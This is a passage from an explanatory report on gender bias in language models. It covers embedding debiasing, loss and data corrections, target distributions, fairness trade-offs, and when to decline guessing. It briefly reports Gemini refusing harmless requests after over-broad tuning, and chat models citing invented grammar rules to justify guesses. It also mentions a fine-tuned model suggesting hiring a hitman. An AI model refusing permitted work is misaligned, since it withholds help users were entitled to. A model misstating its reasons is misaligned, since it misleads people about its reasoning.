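To correct the vectors, they compared ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" and found a single direction that accounts for most of the difference within the pairs. They then subtracted the part along this direction from the vector of every word that ought to be neutral, and rescaled the result to length 1. Bouchouchi and colleagues later did the same kind of subtraction with activations.

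A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. Words that are gendered by definition keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues started from a list of 218 such words and admitted that the choice was subjective.

The correction reduced the share of stereotyped pairs from 19 to 6 per cent. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the corrected ones completed it with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed (62.3 to 62.4, 54.5 to 54.1, and 57.0 both times). Those tests don't measure how likely a nurse is to be a woman, so they show that the correction left other knowledge intact, but not whether what it removed was valuable. The correction also removed less than it seemed to. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language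 Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (Qian, Muaz and colleagues, 2019) cites later work by Gonen and Goldberg showing that stereotypically male and female words still cluster together after this kind of treatment.

Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, so reformers should change society rather than embeddings. They replied that less biased systems might help society a little, and should at least not make matters worse. In their example, someone searches for computer science students at a university where John and Mary have web pages that are nearly identical except for their names. If the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, the search engine could rank John's page above Mary's. They accepted that such associations might be useful statistics in special cases, but advised developers to "err on the side of neutrality".

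### Three facts about nurses

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2025) argues that such corrections cannot fully succeed, because the bias comes from the objective itself. A language model has to match the distribution of human text as closely as possible, and to do that well, it has to capture much of the hidden structure that produced the text. That structure includes grammar and everyday physics, but also prejudice, because "a lot of what's in people's heads sucks".

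His main example is a set of three statements, all of them true in the United States today:

| Statement | What makes it true | Is it acceptable to rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse is a healthcare worker | The meaning of the word | Yes |
| A nurse is likely to wear blue clothing at work | Current custom | Yes |
| A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion | Current custom, and the fact that most nurses are women | In many contexts, no |

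Resnik imagines meeting well-dressed guests at a party. He thinks it would be inappropriate to presume that the women in dresses were more likely than the men in suits to be nurses, even if the statistics supported it. Text prediction gives a model no way to separate an inappropriate presumption like this from a fact about what a word means or a fact about current society. "Nurse" appears near "hospital" more often than near "theater" because of what it means, and near "she" more often than near "he" because of how society currently works. Log loss rewards a model for learning both patterns in the same way. Resnik concludes that harmful bias is not a malfunction, which amounts to saying that the biased answer is the best solution to the training objective.

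He doubts that post-training can repair this, for several reasons. Raters follow a developer's instructions, so their judgements replace the biases of an enormous number of writers with those of a much smaller group. Norms can change faster than companies release models. The KL penalty keeps the new model close to the old one to preserve the structure that makes the old one useful. Nobody can see clearly what post-training has changed inside the model.

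Resnik compares mitigating bias to squeezing a balloon, which then bulges somewhere else. Resnik cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models described African Americans in positive terms but still showed prejudice against their dialect. In a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, training a model to write malicious code also led it to suggest hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband.

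The formula for the best rewarded model supports only part of this. A reward that ignores gender leaves the starting skew in place, but a reward gap of 2.20β turns a 90 per cent skew into equal shares. The penalty therefore does not prevent developers from correcting a bias they have found and measured, and the biases that survive are the ones nobody has noticed. Rudolph and colleagues make a similar point about the main correction methods they review, all of which require someone to first identify the group or kind of association to correct.

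Resnik concludes that the design must change. He suggests models should represent a word's stable meaning separately from whatever happens to be true of the things it names. The meaning of "nurse", for example, does not include gender. He accepts that such models might be less useful, at least for a while.

However, blue clothing is not part of the meaning of "nurse" either, so this division treats the blue clothing and the dress alike. To permit one inference and forbid the other, a model would still need a rule about which facts it may use. People would have to supply that rule, and Resnik expects them to state such rules openly, after informed moral argument. His redesign could make a rule easier to enforce and check.

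### Whether a text predictor can learn the difference

Readers of Resnik's drafts objected, asking how anyone knows that models do not discover these distinctions from text by themselves. Resnik grants that he has no proof, but replies that anyone who thinks they do needs a convincing argument or evidence. He says a model's answers to direct questions are not enough, because a model can answer well while its internal associations stay biased.

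One argument for correcting the model is that people write about norms as well as following or breaking them. They complain when someone takes a female surgeon for a nurse, but seldom when someone takes a person in blue scrubs for a nurse. To predict such passages well, a model has to represent the difference between inferring a job from sex and inferring it from clothing. Log loss therefore rewards the model for learning this difference, but not for acting on it. If people write "she" 90% of the time after "the nurse said that", the best prediction for "she" is still 0.90.

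The experiment by Ganguli and colleagues fits this account, since the largest models' pronouns stopped tracking employment figures only when the instructions told them to avoid stereotypes. Models that had no basis for recognising a stereotype could hardly have done that, so the result is evidence against Resnik's claim that they have no basis for the distinction. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that predicting text gives them no reason to apply it. The work by Bouchouchi and colleagues on associations that persist inside a corrected model also supports Resnik's warning about relying on answers alone.

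*AMBEDKAR* (2025) repeats but does not test Resnik's claim that harmful bias is unavoidable in current designs. It then proposes correcting how a model generates text, the kind of repair Resnik distrusts. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) has more relevant evidence, though it concerns opinion questions in general. It counts a model as biased if the model keeps giving one answer when many would be valid. Four fine-tuned models did this on 35.8 to 77.7 per cent of 4,442 prompt groups. Only about a quarter of these biases survived when the question was asked differently. Those that survived were much more likely to match the pretrained model's top answer, and were harder to remove. Resnik's account fits that quarter well, but the rest depended on how the question was worded.

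Readers had challenged the party example before the paper was published. In the comments on *Stochastic parrots extended*, a 2024 Language Log post about the preprint, Philip Taylor cited British figures showing that women make up 91 per cent of the nursing and midwifery workforce and that male consultant surgeons outnumber female ones by about eight to one. He argued that it is reasonable to believe that a woman at a party of surgeons and nurses is probably a nurse.

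Resnik called this subtler than concluding that she *is* a nurse. He tentatively suggested that the fault lies in using P(nurse | woman), which ignores everything else about the person, when one could include other facts about her, as in P(nurse | woman, A, B, C). He compared it to a bank refusing a loan solely because of the applicant's group.

This reply does little to support his argument. The most accurate predictor also uses all the information it has, so ignoring A, B and C is a mistake by the standard of accuracy too. When a model has only the words "the nurse said that", it has no other information to use. The reply also doesn't explain why one may judge by blue clothing alone, which is a question another reader raised.

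Resnik acknowledges a gap in the wider case for correction. He looked for systematic studies of the real-world harm that language models had caused and found surprisingly few. Most researchers demonstrate biased outputs and infer that they could do harm. He answers that laboratory evidence of possible harm is enough to delay a new drug. That justifies caution, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy or usefulness a developer should give up for a correction.

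### How a correction moves the optimum

A developer who wants equal shares can change the data or the loss so that equal shares become the best solution, without needing a new kind of model.

Developers can balance the data by adding a copy of every training sentence with the gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she" and "father" for "mother". Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation. If 90 per cent of the pronouns after an occupation are female in the original text, 10 per cent are female in the copy, so 50 per cent are female in the combined text. Training takes longer because there is twice as much text.

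Qian and colleagues left the data alone and added a term to the loss. It takes G pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and penalises the model for giving the two words in a pair different probabilities:

L = prediction loss + (λ/G) Σ |ln(probability of female word / probability of male word)|.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With one pair of pronouns and a 90 per cent skew in the text, the expected loss is

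L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q) + λ |ln(q/(1 − q))|.

While q is above one half, the slope is (q − 0.9 + λ)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero at

q = 0.9 − λ.

With λ at 0.1, the best model gives "she" a probability of 0.80. With λ at 0.4, it gives the pronouns equal probability, and a stronger penalty has no further effect.

The penalty applies at every word in the text, though, including places where the gender is already clear. If the nurse is Mr Okafor and "she" never follows, the same calculation gives q = λ. A penalty just strong enough to balance the open sentence would give "she" a 40 per cent chance in the settled one. Qian and colleagues list a version that takes account of context as future work. (They used 223 pairs, which spreads the penalty thinly, so their values of λ are not comparable with these.)

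They trained a small network on about 8.25 million tokens of *Daily Mail* articles, with these results:

| Training | Gap between gendered words after an occupation | Skew in generated text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.447 | 0.531 | 117.8 |
| Swapped copies added | 0.703 | 0.208 | 118.0 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.000 | 0.218 | 121.0 |
| Swapped copies and penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.205 | 118.0 |

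The gap is an average logarithm, so 1.447 corresponds to odds of about 4 to 1, and 0.703 to about 2 to 1. The skew measures how unevenly neutral words occur near male and female words. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The penalty alone raised perplexity by less than 3 per cent.

The articles themselves had a skew of 0.340, so the ordinary model amplified the skew in its data. With swapped copies, the best solution has no gap, so the remaining 2 to 1 gap must mean the model failed to reach it. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that balancing the data is not enough. Another possible cause is that their network started from word embeddings already trained on unbalanced text.

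### Aiming at equal shares or at the workforce

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, let the developer choose the target. They define bias as the distance from a desired distribution, which can be equal shares or the shares in US labour statistics for 2024. For an occupation with target shares t and model shares m, the distance is

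D = ½ Σ t ln(t/m),

where the sum covers men and women. Fine-tuning lowers the average of D.

They used 225 occupations, grouped as mostly male, mostly female, or balanced. For the labour target, they divided each group's loss by its own running average so that a group far from its target did not dominate the training. They also made smaller adjustments for groups whose results fluctuated. They tested the models on occupations and sentence patterns held back from training.

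| Model and target | Distance before | Distance after | Cost to language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, equal shares | 0.096 | 0.0004 | Loss up 4.7% |
| BERT-base, labour statistics | 0.136 | 0.044 | Loss up 17.1% |
| BERT-large, labour statistics | 0.076 | 0.030 | Loss up 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), labour statistics | 0.118 | 0.051 | Perplexity up 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), labour statistics | 0.123 | 0.057 | Perplexity up 6.1% |

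The equal target was much easier to hit, probably because the same rule applies to every job. To match labour statistics for an occupation absent from fine-tuning, a model must have learned that occupation's share or be able to infer it. The method of weighting the groups contributed little. Without it, BERT-base still reached 0.048 and BERT-large 0.030. Adding the ordinary prediction loss as a second goal helped more, reducing the deterioration in BERT-large from 56.3 to 27.8 per cent while bringing it slightly closer to the target. All these models maintained their performance on standard language tasks.

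The Llama figures need more caution. Before any correction, the larger Llama model scored 0.0008 against equal shares, which suggests almost no gender bias. Yet Bouchouchi and colleagues found that a Llama 3.1 model made nearly every electrician a man. The measurement may explain the conflict, because Shrestha and Srinivasan calculated Llama's shares from the loss on whole sentences, which is usually averaged over the words. If it was here, a 9 to 1 preference on one word of an eight-word sentence would shrink to about 1.3 to 1, or 57 per cent against 43. Fine-tuning the model until the average reached 9 to 1 could then make it name the same gender almost every time. The results show that fine-tuning moved this measure towards the labour statistics, but not that Llama would write about men and women in those proportions.

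### Revising what people picture

Rudolph and colleagues see these techniques as a tool for conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of the concepts people use. A familiar example is the campaign to change the concept of rape to include rape within marriage. They argue that a concept has typical features as well as a definition, and that reformers should care about both. People who agree that a man can be a nurse may still picture a woman, and so mistake a male nurse for a doctor. A widely used model that wrote about more male nurses might shift that picture, though whether models change people's beliefs this way is a separate, empirical question.

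They distinguish three kinds of biased generalisation:

| Kind | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False | A model links "nurse" with female pronouns 95 per cent of the time when 85 per cent of nurses are women | It is inaccurate |
| True but fragile | The model says 85 per cent, but only social arrangements keep the figure there | It may fail when circumstances change |
| True and robust | Women are shorter than men on average, so a coach passes over Jan for a basketball team | It may treat Jan unfairly, since she may be tall or an excellent player |

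Rudolph and colleagues think correction can be appropriate for all three kinds of generalisation (false, true but fragile, and robust), but stay neutral on whether developers should remove every robust one. When a generalisation is false, the target for correction is obvious, here 85 per cent. When it is true but fragile, its fragility is a reason to doubt that the current figure should be permanent, but doesn't show which figure would be better. Rudolph and colleagues recommend judging such cases one at a time, and worry that a few companies will make the choice for everybody.

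### Which distribution would be fair

To correct a model, a developer has to decide what shares to aim at, and this is the hardest problem for the proposal. Equal shares are simple and easy to check. They work reasonably well for men and women, whose numbers are about equal, but badly for groups of different sizes. If a minority makes up 10 per cent of a country, equal shares for the minority and the majority would give the minority half of the characters in stories set there. The result would also change with the number of groups on the developer's list.

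Population shares avoid that problem but require a choice of population. A model with users everywhere might follow the world population, but this would poorly represent the people in a Norwegian village. National figures would suit the village better, but they don't determine who should hold which job.

The best target for the correction is the share of men and women each occupation would have in a just society, since the original complaint was about injustice. But nobody has seen such a society, so we don't know what those shares would be. Men and women might still prefer different work on average, in which case equal shares would overcorrect. Today's preferences are a poor guide, because injustice may have shaped them too.

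This uncertainty does not rule out every correction. In the hypothetical occupation, women hold 80 per cent of the jobs and writers use female pronouns 90 per cent of the time. Someone who favours the workforce figure would agree that 0.90 is too high, as would someone who favours equal shares or thinks a just society would have fewer women in the job than there are now. They can all support a move to 0.80, which raises the expected loss by about 0.037 nats per pronoun. Only some of them would support going on to 0.50, which raises the loss by 0.368 nats in total, about ten times as much.

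The target also determines the direction of the correction. Chen, Zhan and colleagues found that women were already the majority of characters in stories written by recent chat models. A developer who wanted equal shares would have to add men in many occupations, and increasing the share of women across the board would make the imbalance worse.

### When standards of fairness conflict

A model that scores individual people raises a further difficulty. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider a score for how likely someone is to have a property, such as being qualified for a job. They examine three conditions:

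- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
- People who lack the property get the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions generalise the demand for equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

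The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of people who have the property, and x the average score of people who lack it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p.

Suppose the base rates are 0.50 for men and 0.32 for women, and that x and y are the same for both. The men's equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the women's equation, 0.68x + 0.32y = 0.32, gives 0.36x = 0. So x must be 0 and y must be 1, which is perfect prediction.

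An imperfect score therefore has to break one of the conditions. Suppose again that 80 per cent of applicants with strong applications are qualified, and 20 per cent of those with weak ones. This time half of the men but only a fifth of the women have strong applications. The model scores strong applications 0.8 and weak ones 0.2, which is calibrated for both sexes, and the employer accepts everyone who scores 0.8:

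| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 50% | 32% |
| Average score of the qualified | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score of the unqualified | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Share of the qualified who are accepted | 80% | 50% |
| Share of the unqualified who are accepted | 20% | 6% |

The score means the same thing for everyone and the employer applies one rule, yet a qualified woman is much less likely to get the job than a qualified man. In the similar dispute over COMPAS, the risk score used in Florida, critics showed that its errors fell unequally on black and white defendants, and defenders showed that it was calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can be both calibrated and balanced in its errors across groups, even approximately, only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

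*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) replies that the scores can stay calibrated while the decisions have equal error rates. In the example, the employer could keep the scores but accept a random 68 per cent of the strong men, all of the strong women and a random 8 per cent of the weak women. The employer would then accept about 54 per cent of qualified people and 14 per cent of unqualified people in each group. With equal numbers of men and women, the share of correct decisions would fall from 80 to 73 per cent, and about a third of the strong men would lose their places by lottery. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) warns that altering an algorithm can present the people affected with difficult choices of this kind.

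The theorem does not justify leaving a model uncorrected, because it covers every way of assigning scores, including an uncorrected model's and a human judge's. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any one condition over the others. The theorem also applies only when there is a fact about each person against which to check the score, and a nurse in a story has no gender until the model assigns one. A simpler conflict remains even in stories. When scores are calibrated for a group, their average equals the group's base rate, so if women hold 80 per cent of the posts in an occupation, no set of probabilities can both match the workforce and give men and women equal shares.

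## The case for letting the task decide, or declining to guess

A model doesn't have to use the same probabilities for every task. People ask it for statistics, stories, translations and advice, and an output that serves one of these purposes can fail another. Some writers conclude that the right output depends on the task. A related view is that for some tasks the best output contains no guess about gender.

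### One occupation, five requests

Suppose that women hold 80 per cent of the nursing posts in some country, and a user there makes five requests. The model can match the workforce, aim for equal shares, or decline to guess:

| Request | Match the workforce | Equal shares | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of nurses are women? | "80 per cent" | "Half" | No figure |
| Write a story about a nurse | A woman in eight stories out of ten | A woman in five stories out of ten | A nurse whose sex the story never reveals |
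| Translate the Turkish "o bir hemşire" ("he is a nurse" or "she is a nurse") | "She", always or eight times in ten | "She" half the time | Both translations, or "they" |
| Who is "she" in "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late"? | Usually the nurse | Either person, at random | "The sentence doesn't say" |
| Rank these applicants for a nursing job | Women score higher for resembling current nurses | Equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist | No ranking, or one that ignores sex |

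The question about the share of nurses has a correct answer, so only matching the actual figure answers it. "Half" is false, and declining to answer withholds a figure the user could find in a labour survey.

When a model writes stories, you can see what share of its nurses are women only by counting across many stories. A novelist who wants a believable hospital ward may prefer eight women among ten nurses, while a publisher of children's books may prefer five. Neither choice would be an error, because these are not factual questions.

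The Turkish pronoun "o" does not mark gender, even when it refers to a particular man or woman. If sentences about nurses reflect the workforce, in which 80 per cent are women, a model that always translates "o" as "she" is right 80 per cent of the time, more often than one that chooses between "he" and "she" at random. A model that offers both translations always includes the right one, and a user who knows the nurse's gender can pick it.

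In the sentence about the late phone call, the workforce figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose half of all doctors are women, and the doctor and the nurse are equally likely to be the late one. The probability that "she" is the nurse is then

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62.

A model that always picks the nurse would be wrong in nearly four cases out of ten, whereas answering that the sentence doesn't give enough information to tell would always be correct.

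For the ranking, the share of nurses who are women is the wrong kind of information. It describes who holds the job, while the employer wants to know who would do it well. If the population is half male, a model that scores applicants by their resemblance to current nurses could give a woman four times the odds of a man with the same CV. Equal numbers cause a different problem. If 80 women and 20 men apply for ten places on a shortlist, five places for each sex would give every man a 25 per cent chance and every woman about 6 per cent. Ignoring sex would give everyone 10 per cent on average, if the men and women are equally well qualified. (Whether a model may ever use an accurate group average to judge an applicant is a separate dispute.)

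### Judging bias against a purpose

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, give a philosophical basis for treating these requests differently. They use "bias" neutrally, for any deviation from a standard, so the same output can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They cite US labour figures in which women make up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both occupations deviate from the sex ratio of the general population. Judging whether either deviates from a moral standard requires knowing how the disparity arose and deciding what the distribution of jobs ought to be.

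Danks and London therefore recommend starting with the role a system will play and the norms that apply there. This sometimes means choosing a statistical bias. An algorithm that allocates healthcare will affect the future health of a population, so its developers might train it on the distribution they want to see instead of the one that exists. The result would be statistically biased but not biased by the developers' moral standard.

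On their account, some biases arise only when people use a system. A self-driving car that learned on American roads would perform badly in Britain, where people drive on the left, even though nothing went wrong in its training. People can also mistake the information in an output for the information they need, as when someone reads a text predictor's 0.90 for "she" as the share of nurses who are women.

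Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, find this definition too broad, since it would make every crime a bias relative to the standard of legal behaviour. They adopt an account from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, on which a bias violates a standard of symmetry that is relevant in the context. A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, though nobody need have done anything wrong. Waters and Honenberger argue that when a bias in an AI system is unacceptable, it is almost always for at least one of these reasons:

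- It makes the system less accurate about something it is supposed to represent.
- It leads to an unfair distribution of resources, including attention and representation.
- It departs from a valid ideal of reasoning, such as the rules of logic or probability.

These reasons separate several cases in the table. Telling a user that half of all nurses are women is inaccurate. Making every fictional nurse a woman asserts nothing false, so anyone who objects has to argue that the depiction is unfair. The chat models that Kotek and colleagues tested sometimes gave an invented grammar rule as the reason for a guess about "she", which is bad reasoning even when the guess is right. A bias can also be wrong for more than one reason. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club", which Waters and Honenberger count as both an error about who was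 qualified and unequal treatment of the applicants.

One proposal is for developers to preserve a bias that accurately represents the world, but "quarantine" it from unfair effects on decisions. For example, a health service could use the true share of female nurses to plan its changing rooms, but not to decide whom to hire. This separation is harder to achieve inside a language model, where the same associations influence every kind of output.

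Waters and Honenberger do not apply their own advice consistently. They accept a model that links "prostate" more strongly with "male" than with "female", but they call the same bias for "doctor" unacceptable and suggest retraining. In a country where most doctors are men, the link between "doctor" and "male" also represents the world, so their advice would be to keep it and control how the model uses it. They do say their reasons are a guide to evidence and argument, not a mechanical test.

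Language models mostly produce speech, which has its own standards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, start from a traditional classification of utterances by what a speaker does with them. An assertion is meant to describe the world and is true or false. Advice is good if it suits the listener's needs and serves an end the listener has reason to pursue. A promise is good if the speaker keeps it. They conclude that there is "unlikely to be a single evaluative yardstick" for what a conversational system produces.

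Stating the share of female nurses is an assertion, and ranking applicants is a way of advising the employer. A sentence in a story, such as "The nurse put on her coat", has the grammar of an assertion but isn't one.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the norms depend on the kind of conversation. Scientific discussion aims at knowledge, so it requires accuracy and a clear line between fact and opinion. Public political discussion also has to let people who disagree cooperate, so it requires civility, meaning mutual respect and tolerance. For example, the true remark that most nurses are women belongs in a report on hospital staffing, but it could be rude as a reply to a man who has just introduced himself as a nurse.

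### When to decline

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also draw on Grice's rules of conversation, two of which bear on declining to guess. One is that speakers should not say things they lack adequate evidence for, which favours declining when a sentence leaves a person's gender open. The other is that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs, which counts against declining when the answer is available.

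A short calculation shows how to weigh the two. Let p be the probability that the best guess is right, w the harm done by a wrong answer and d the harm done by giving no answer. Guessing causes an average harm of (1 − p)w, so declining is better when

(1 − p)w > d.

For the doctor and the nurse, p is 0.62, so declining is better if a wrong answer is more than about 2.6 times as bad as no answer. For the Turkish sentence, p is 0.80, so a wrong answer has to be more than five times as bad. Offering both translations makes d very small, because the user still gets what they asked for. Accuracy counts a missing answer as wrong, so w equals d, and a model trained only for accuracy does best by always guessing.

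This rule doesn't justify everything opponents of guessing want. For a speech and language pathologist in the United States, p is 0.97, so declining to guess is justified only if a wrong guess is more than 33 times as bad as no answer. Under this rule, guessing is easiest to justify in the occupations with the strongest stereotypes. Someone who thinks a model should never infer a person's gender from their job needs an objection to the inference itself, beyond the risk of error. The harms also fall on different people, since a wrong pronoun may offend the person described, while the user does the extra work of choosing between two translations.

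Declining to guess works best when the evidence is weak and the user can easily supply the missing fact. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, cite Google Translate, which offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish "o bir doktor". They like this solution because the user, rather than the software, openly makes the choice.

Offering both versions is harder in longer texts. If a story mentions ten people without revealing their gender, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations of "he" and "she". A translator into English can use "they" for all ten, but a translator into French usually has to choose, because French has different words for a male nurse (*infirmier*) and a female nurse (*infirmière*).

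Declining to guess is a mistake when the text gives the answer. If an earlier sentence introduced the nurse as Mr Okafor, using "they" discards information the writer supplied, and answering "cannot be determined" is wrong. A model that always answered "unknown" on *BBQ* would get only half of the questions right, because the other half include enough context to answer them.

### Correcting everything in the same way

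In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini assistant produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Google apologised and paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. In a blog post, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests.

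The tuning suits a request for a picture of a doctor, where the user has left the person's appearance open. A request for a German soldier in 1943 is different, because history limits who the soldier could have been. Google designed the correction for the first kind of request, but it also affected the second. Suspending all pictures of people was a way of declining to guess, and it stopped the acceptable pictures along with the false ones.

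Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure in text. In January 2025, they asked Gemini to suggest actors to play the last emperor of China, and told it not to rely on stereotypes. One of its suggestions was Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor.

They argue that fairness research has focused too much on treating groups identically. Of 37 earlier sets of fairness tests for language models, 32 reward a model for treating groups identically. More than half of the 37 also don't specify whether the output should describe the world as it is or as it should be. For example, a test that has a model complete "The woman worked as" doesn't indicate which is wanted.

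Their own tests measure what they call difference awareness, the ability to recognise when a difference between groups matters. The tests consist of eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four sets are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or when American law permits an employer to consider religion. The other four require judgments based on stated values, such as which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful. The right answer singles out one group in half of each set's questions and treats both groups the same in the other half.

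Let A be the number of times a model singles out the correct group in the first thousand questions, and E the number of times it singles out either group in the second thousand. The two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + E).

A model that always answers "both the same" scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the correct group whenever there is one, scores 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random answers score about a third on both.

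Wang and colleagues tested ten chat models in late 2024. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had almost perfect scores of at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new tests. Among the ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

They then added four instructions that earlier researchers had proposed for reducing bias, such as asking the model to make sure its answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. On three of the larger models, these instructions lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer when told to be fair, and said that neither men nor women were. An instruction that might improve a story had therefore made an answer about statistics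 wrong.

The opposite instruction, which encouraged models to notice differences, was no better as a general rule. It raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models also began to single out groups when they shouldn't. In the five cases where Wang and colleagues could test a base model, the post-trained version did better on both scores, so post-training as a whole did not cause the problem.

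The exact numbers are uncertain because they can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) gave Gemma 2 the same tests with 22 combinations of prompt wording. The model's difference awareness ranged from 0.14 to 0.71 on the occupation facts and from 0.02 to 0.83 on questions about affirmative action. Another model, Ministral 3, varied much less on the occupation facts, from 0.59 to 0.73.

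The questions about values also have answers that many people would dispute. One set assumes that employers should try to recruit more people from minorities underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so a model that disagrees gets a low score without making a factual mistake. The instructions to be unbiased had their largest effects on these sets. The reversed answers about occupations are stronger evidence against uniform correction, because labour statistics show they are wrong.

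### Can a model tell which task it has?

The main objection to letting the task decide is that a general-purpose model often has to guess what the task is. Suppose a user asks for a list of ten nurses with names and ages. The user might want realistic records for testing hospital software, in which case eight of the nurses should be women, or a balanced cast for a school play, in which case five should be. If the model gives these purposes probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the best prediction for each nurse is

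0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

If the model used this prediction to choose each nurse's gender separately, the list would contain about seven women, which suits neither user. The model would do better to choose one purpose for the whole list and state that assumption, or to ask. Users can also state their purpose, since large models can follow instructions about which distribution to use. But many won't think to do so, and being asked about every nurse would be tiresome.

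Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested whether models can recognise when groups should be treated differently. They used the four sets of questions about values with ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. So they had each model first judge whether the situation called for treating the groups differently, and then answer the question taking that judgement into account. This method produced higher difference awareness than any of four other ways of prompting in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

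But the first judgements were poor. Different treatment was warranted in half of the situations in each set, so a good judge would find it warranted about half the time. GPT-5.6 Luna judged it warranted in 96.7 per cent of the affirmative-action questions and 10.6 per cent of those about cultural appropriation. Llama 3 did so at least 98.9 per cent of the time in every set. For nine of the ten models, the rate was on average more than 30 percentage points away from one half. Some of the gain in difference awareness may therefore come from models that judge different treatment warranted almost everywhere, which that score doesn't penalise.

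Zhang and colleagues also replaced the models' first judgements with the correct ones. The final answers improved on affirmative action and cultural appropriation, but hardly changed on the two sets about harmful assumptions and phrases. So a model can still answer badly when it is given the correct judgement about which kind of case it has.

Even a model that always recognised its task would need a standard for judging its answer. Some requests make the standard obvious. Someone who asks what share of nurses are women wants the true figure, and someone who asks for a picture of a historical army wants one that fits the history. But a request for a story about a nurse contains no such standard, and the novelist and the publisher could word it the same way. Letting the task decide therefore doesn't settle whether eight in ten of the nurses in these stories should be women, or five in ten.

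Supporters of the task-based view largely accept this. Danks and London describe such choices as questions about human values that technology cannot fully answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that ideas of civil speech vary between cultures and periods, and that in a caste-based or patriarchal society the customary forms of respect may express rank instead of equality. They prefer the values that civility is meant to serve, and use democratic theory to identify them, so a developer who follows their approach chooses a political ideal as well as a style of conversation.

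## Whether an accurate generalisation can wrong the person it is applied to

If guesses about people's jobs or genders are nearly always right, an objection to them has to rest on more than the risk of error. Philosophers disagree about whether any such objection succeeds. Most of their examples involve people guessing about other people.

A guest at a hospital party where nine in ten of the women are nurses might ask a woman which ward she nurses on, only to learn that she is a surgeon. The guest reasoned from a true figure, but many people would still say that the surgeon has grounds for complaint. Resnik's judgement about nurses and dresses relies on much the same intuition.

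Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, discusses an incident at a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin gave at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin had been the club's first Black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its attendants were Black.

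Basu's *Radical Moral Encroachment* describes an imaginary club with 500 guests, five of them Black, and 50 staff, all of them Black. Everyone wears evening dress. A Black man in the lobby therefore has a 50/55 chance, or about 91 per cent, of being a member of staff. Anyone who assumes that he is staff will usually be right, but will be wrong every time about the five Black guests. The other 495 guests never face this mistake.

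### Gendler's dilemma

Gendler does not think the woman neglected the statistics. To show why statistics matter, Gendler borrows an example from a CIA guide for intelligence analysts. A pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80 per cent of the time reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked him, in an area where 85 per cent of the fighters are Vietnamese. Out of 100 fighters, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. His report therefore has only a 41 per cent chance (12/29) of being right, and anyone who ignores the base rate will trust it too much.

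The same rule seems to support the woman at the club. Many readers also apply it to Franklin when they guess from the title of his book, *From Slavery to Freedom*, that he was Black.

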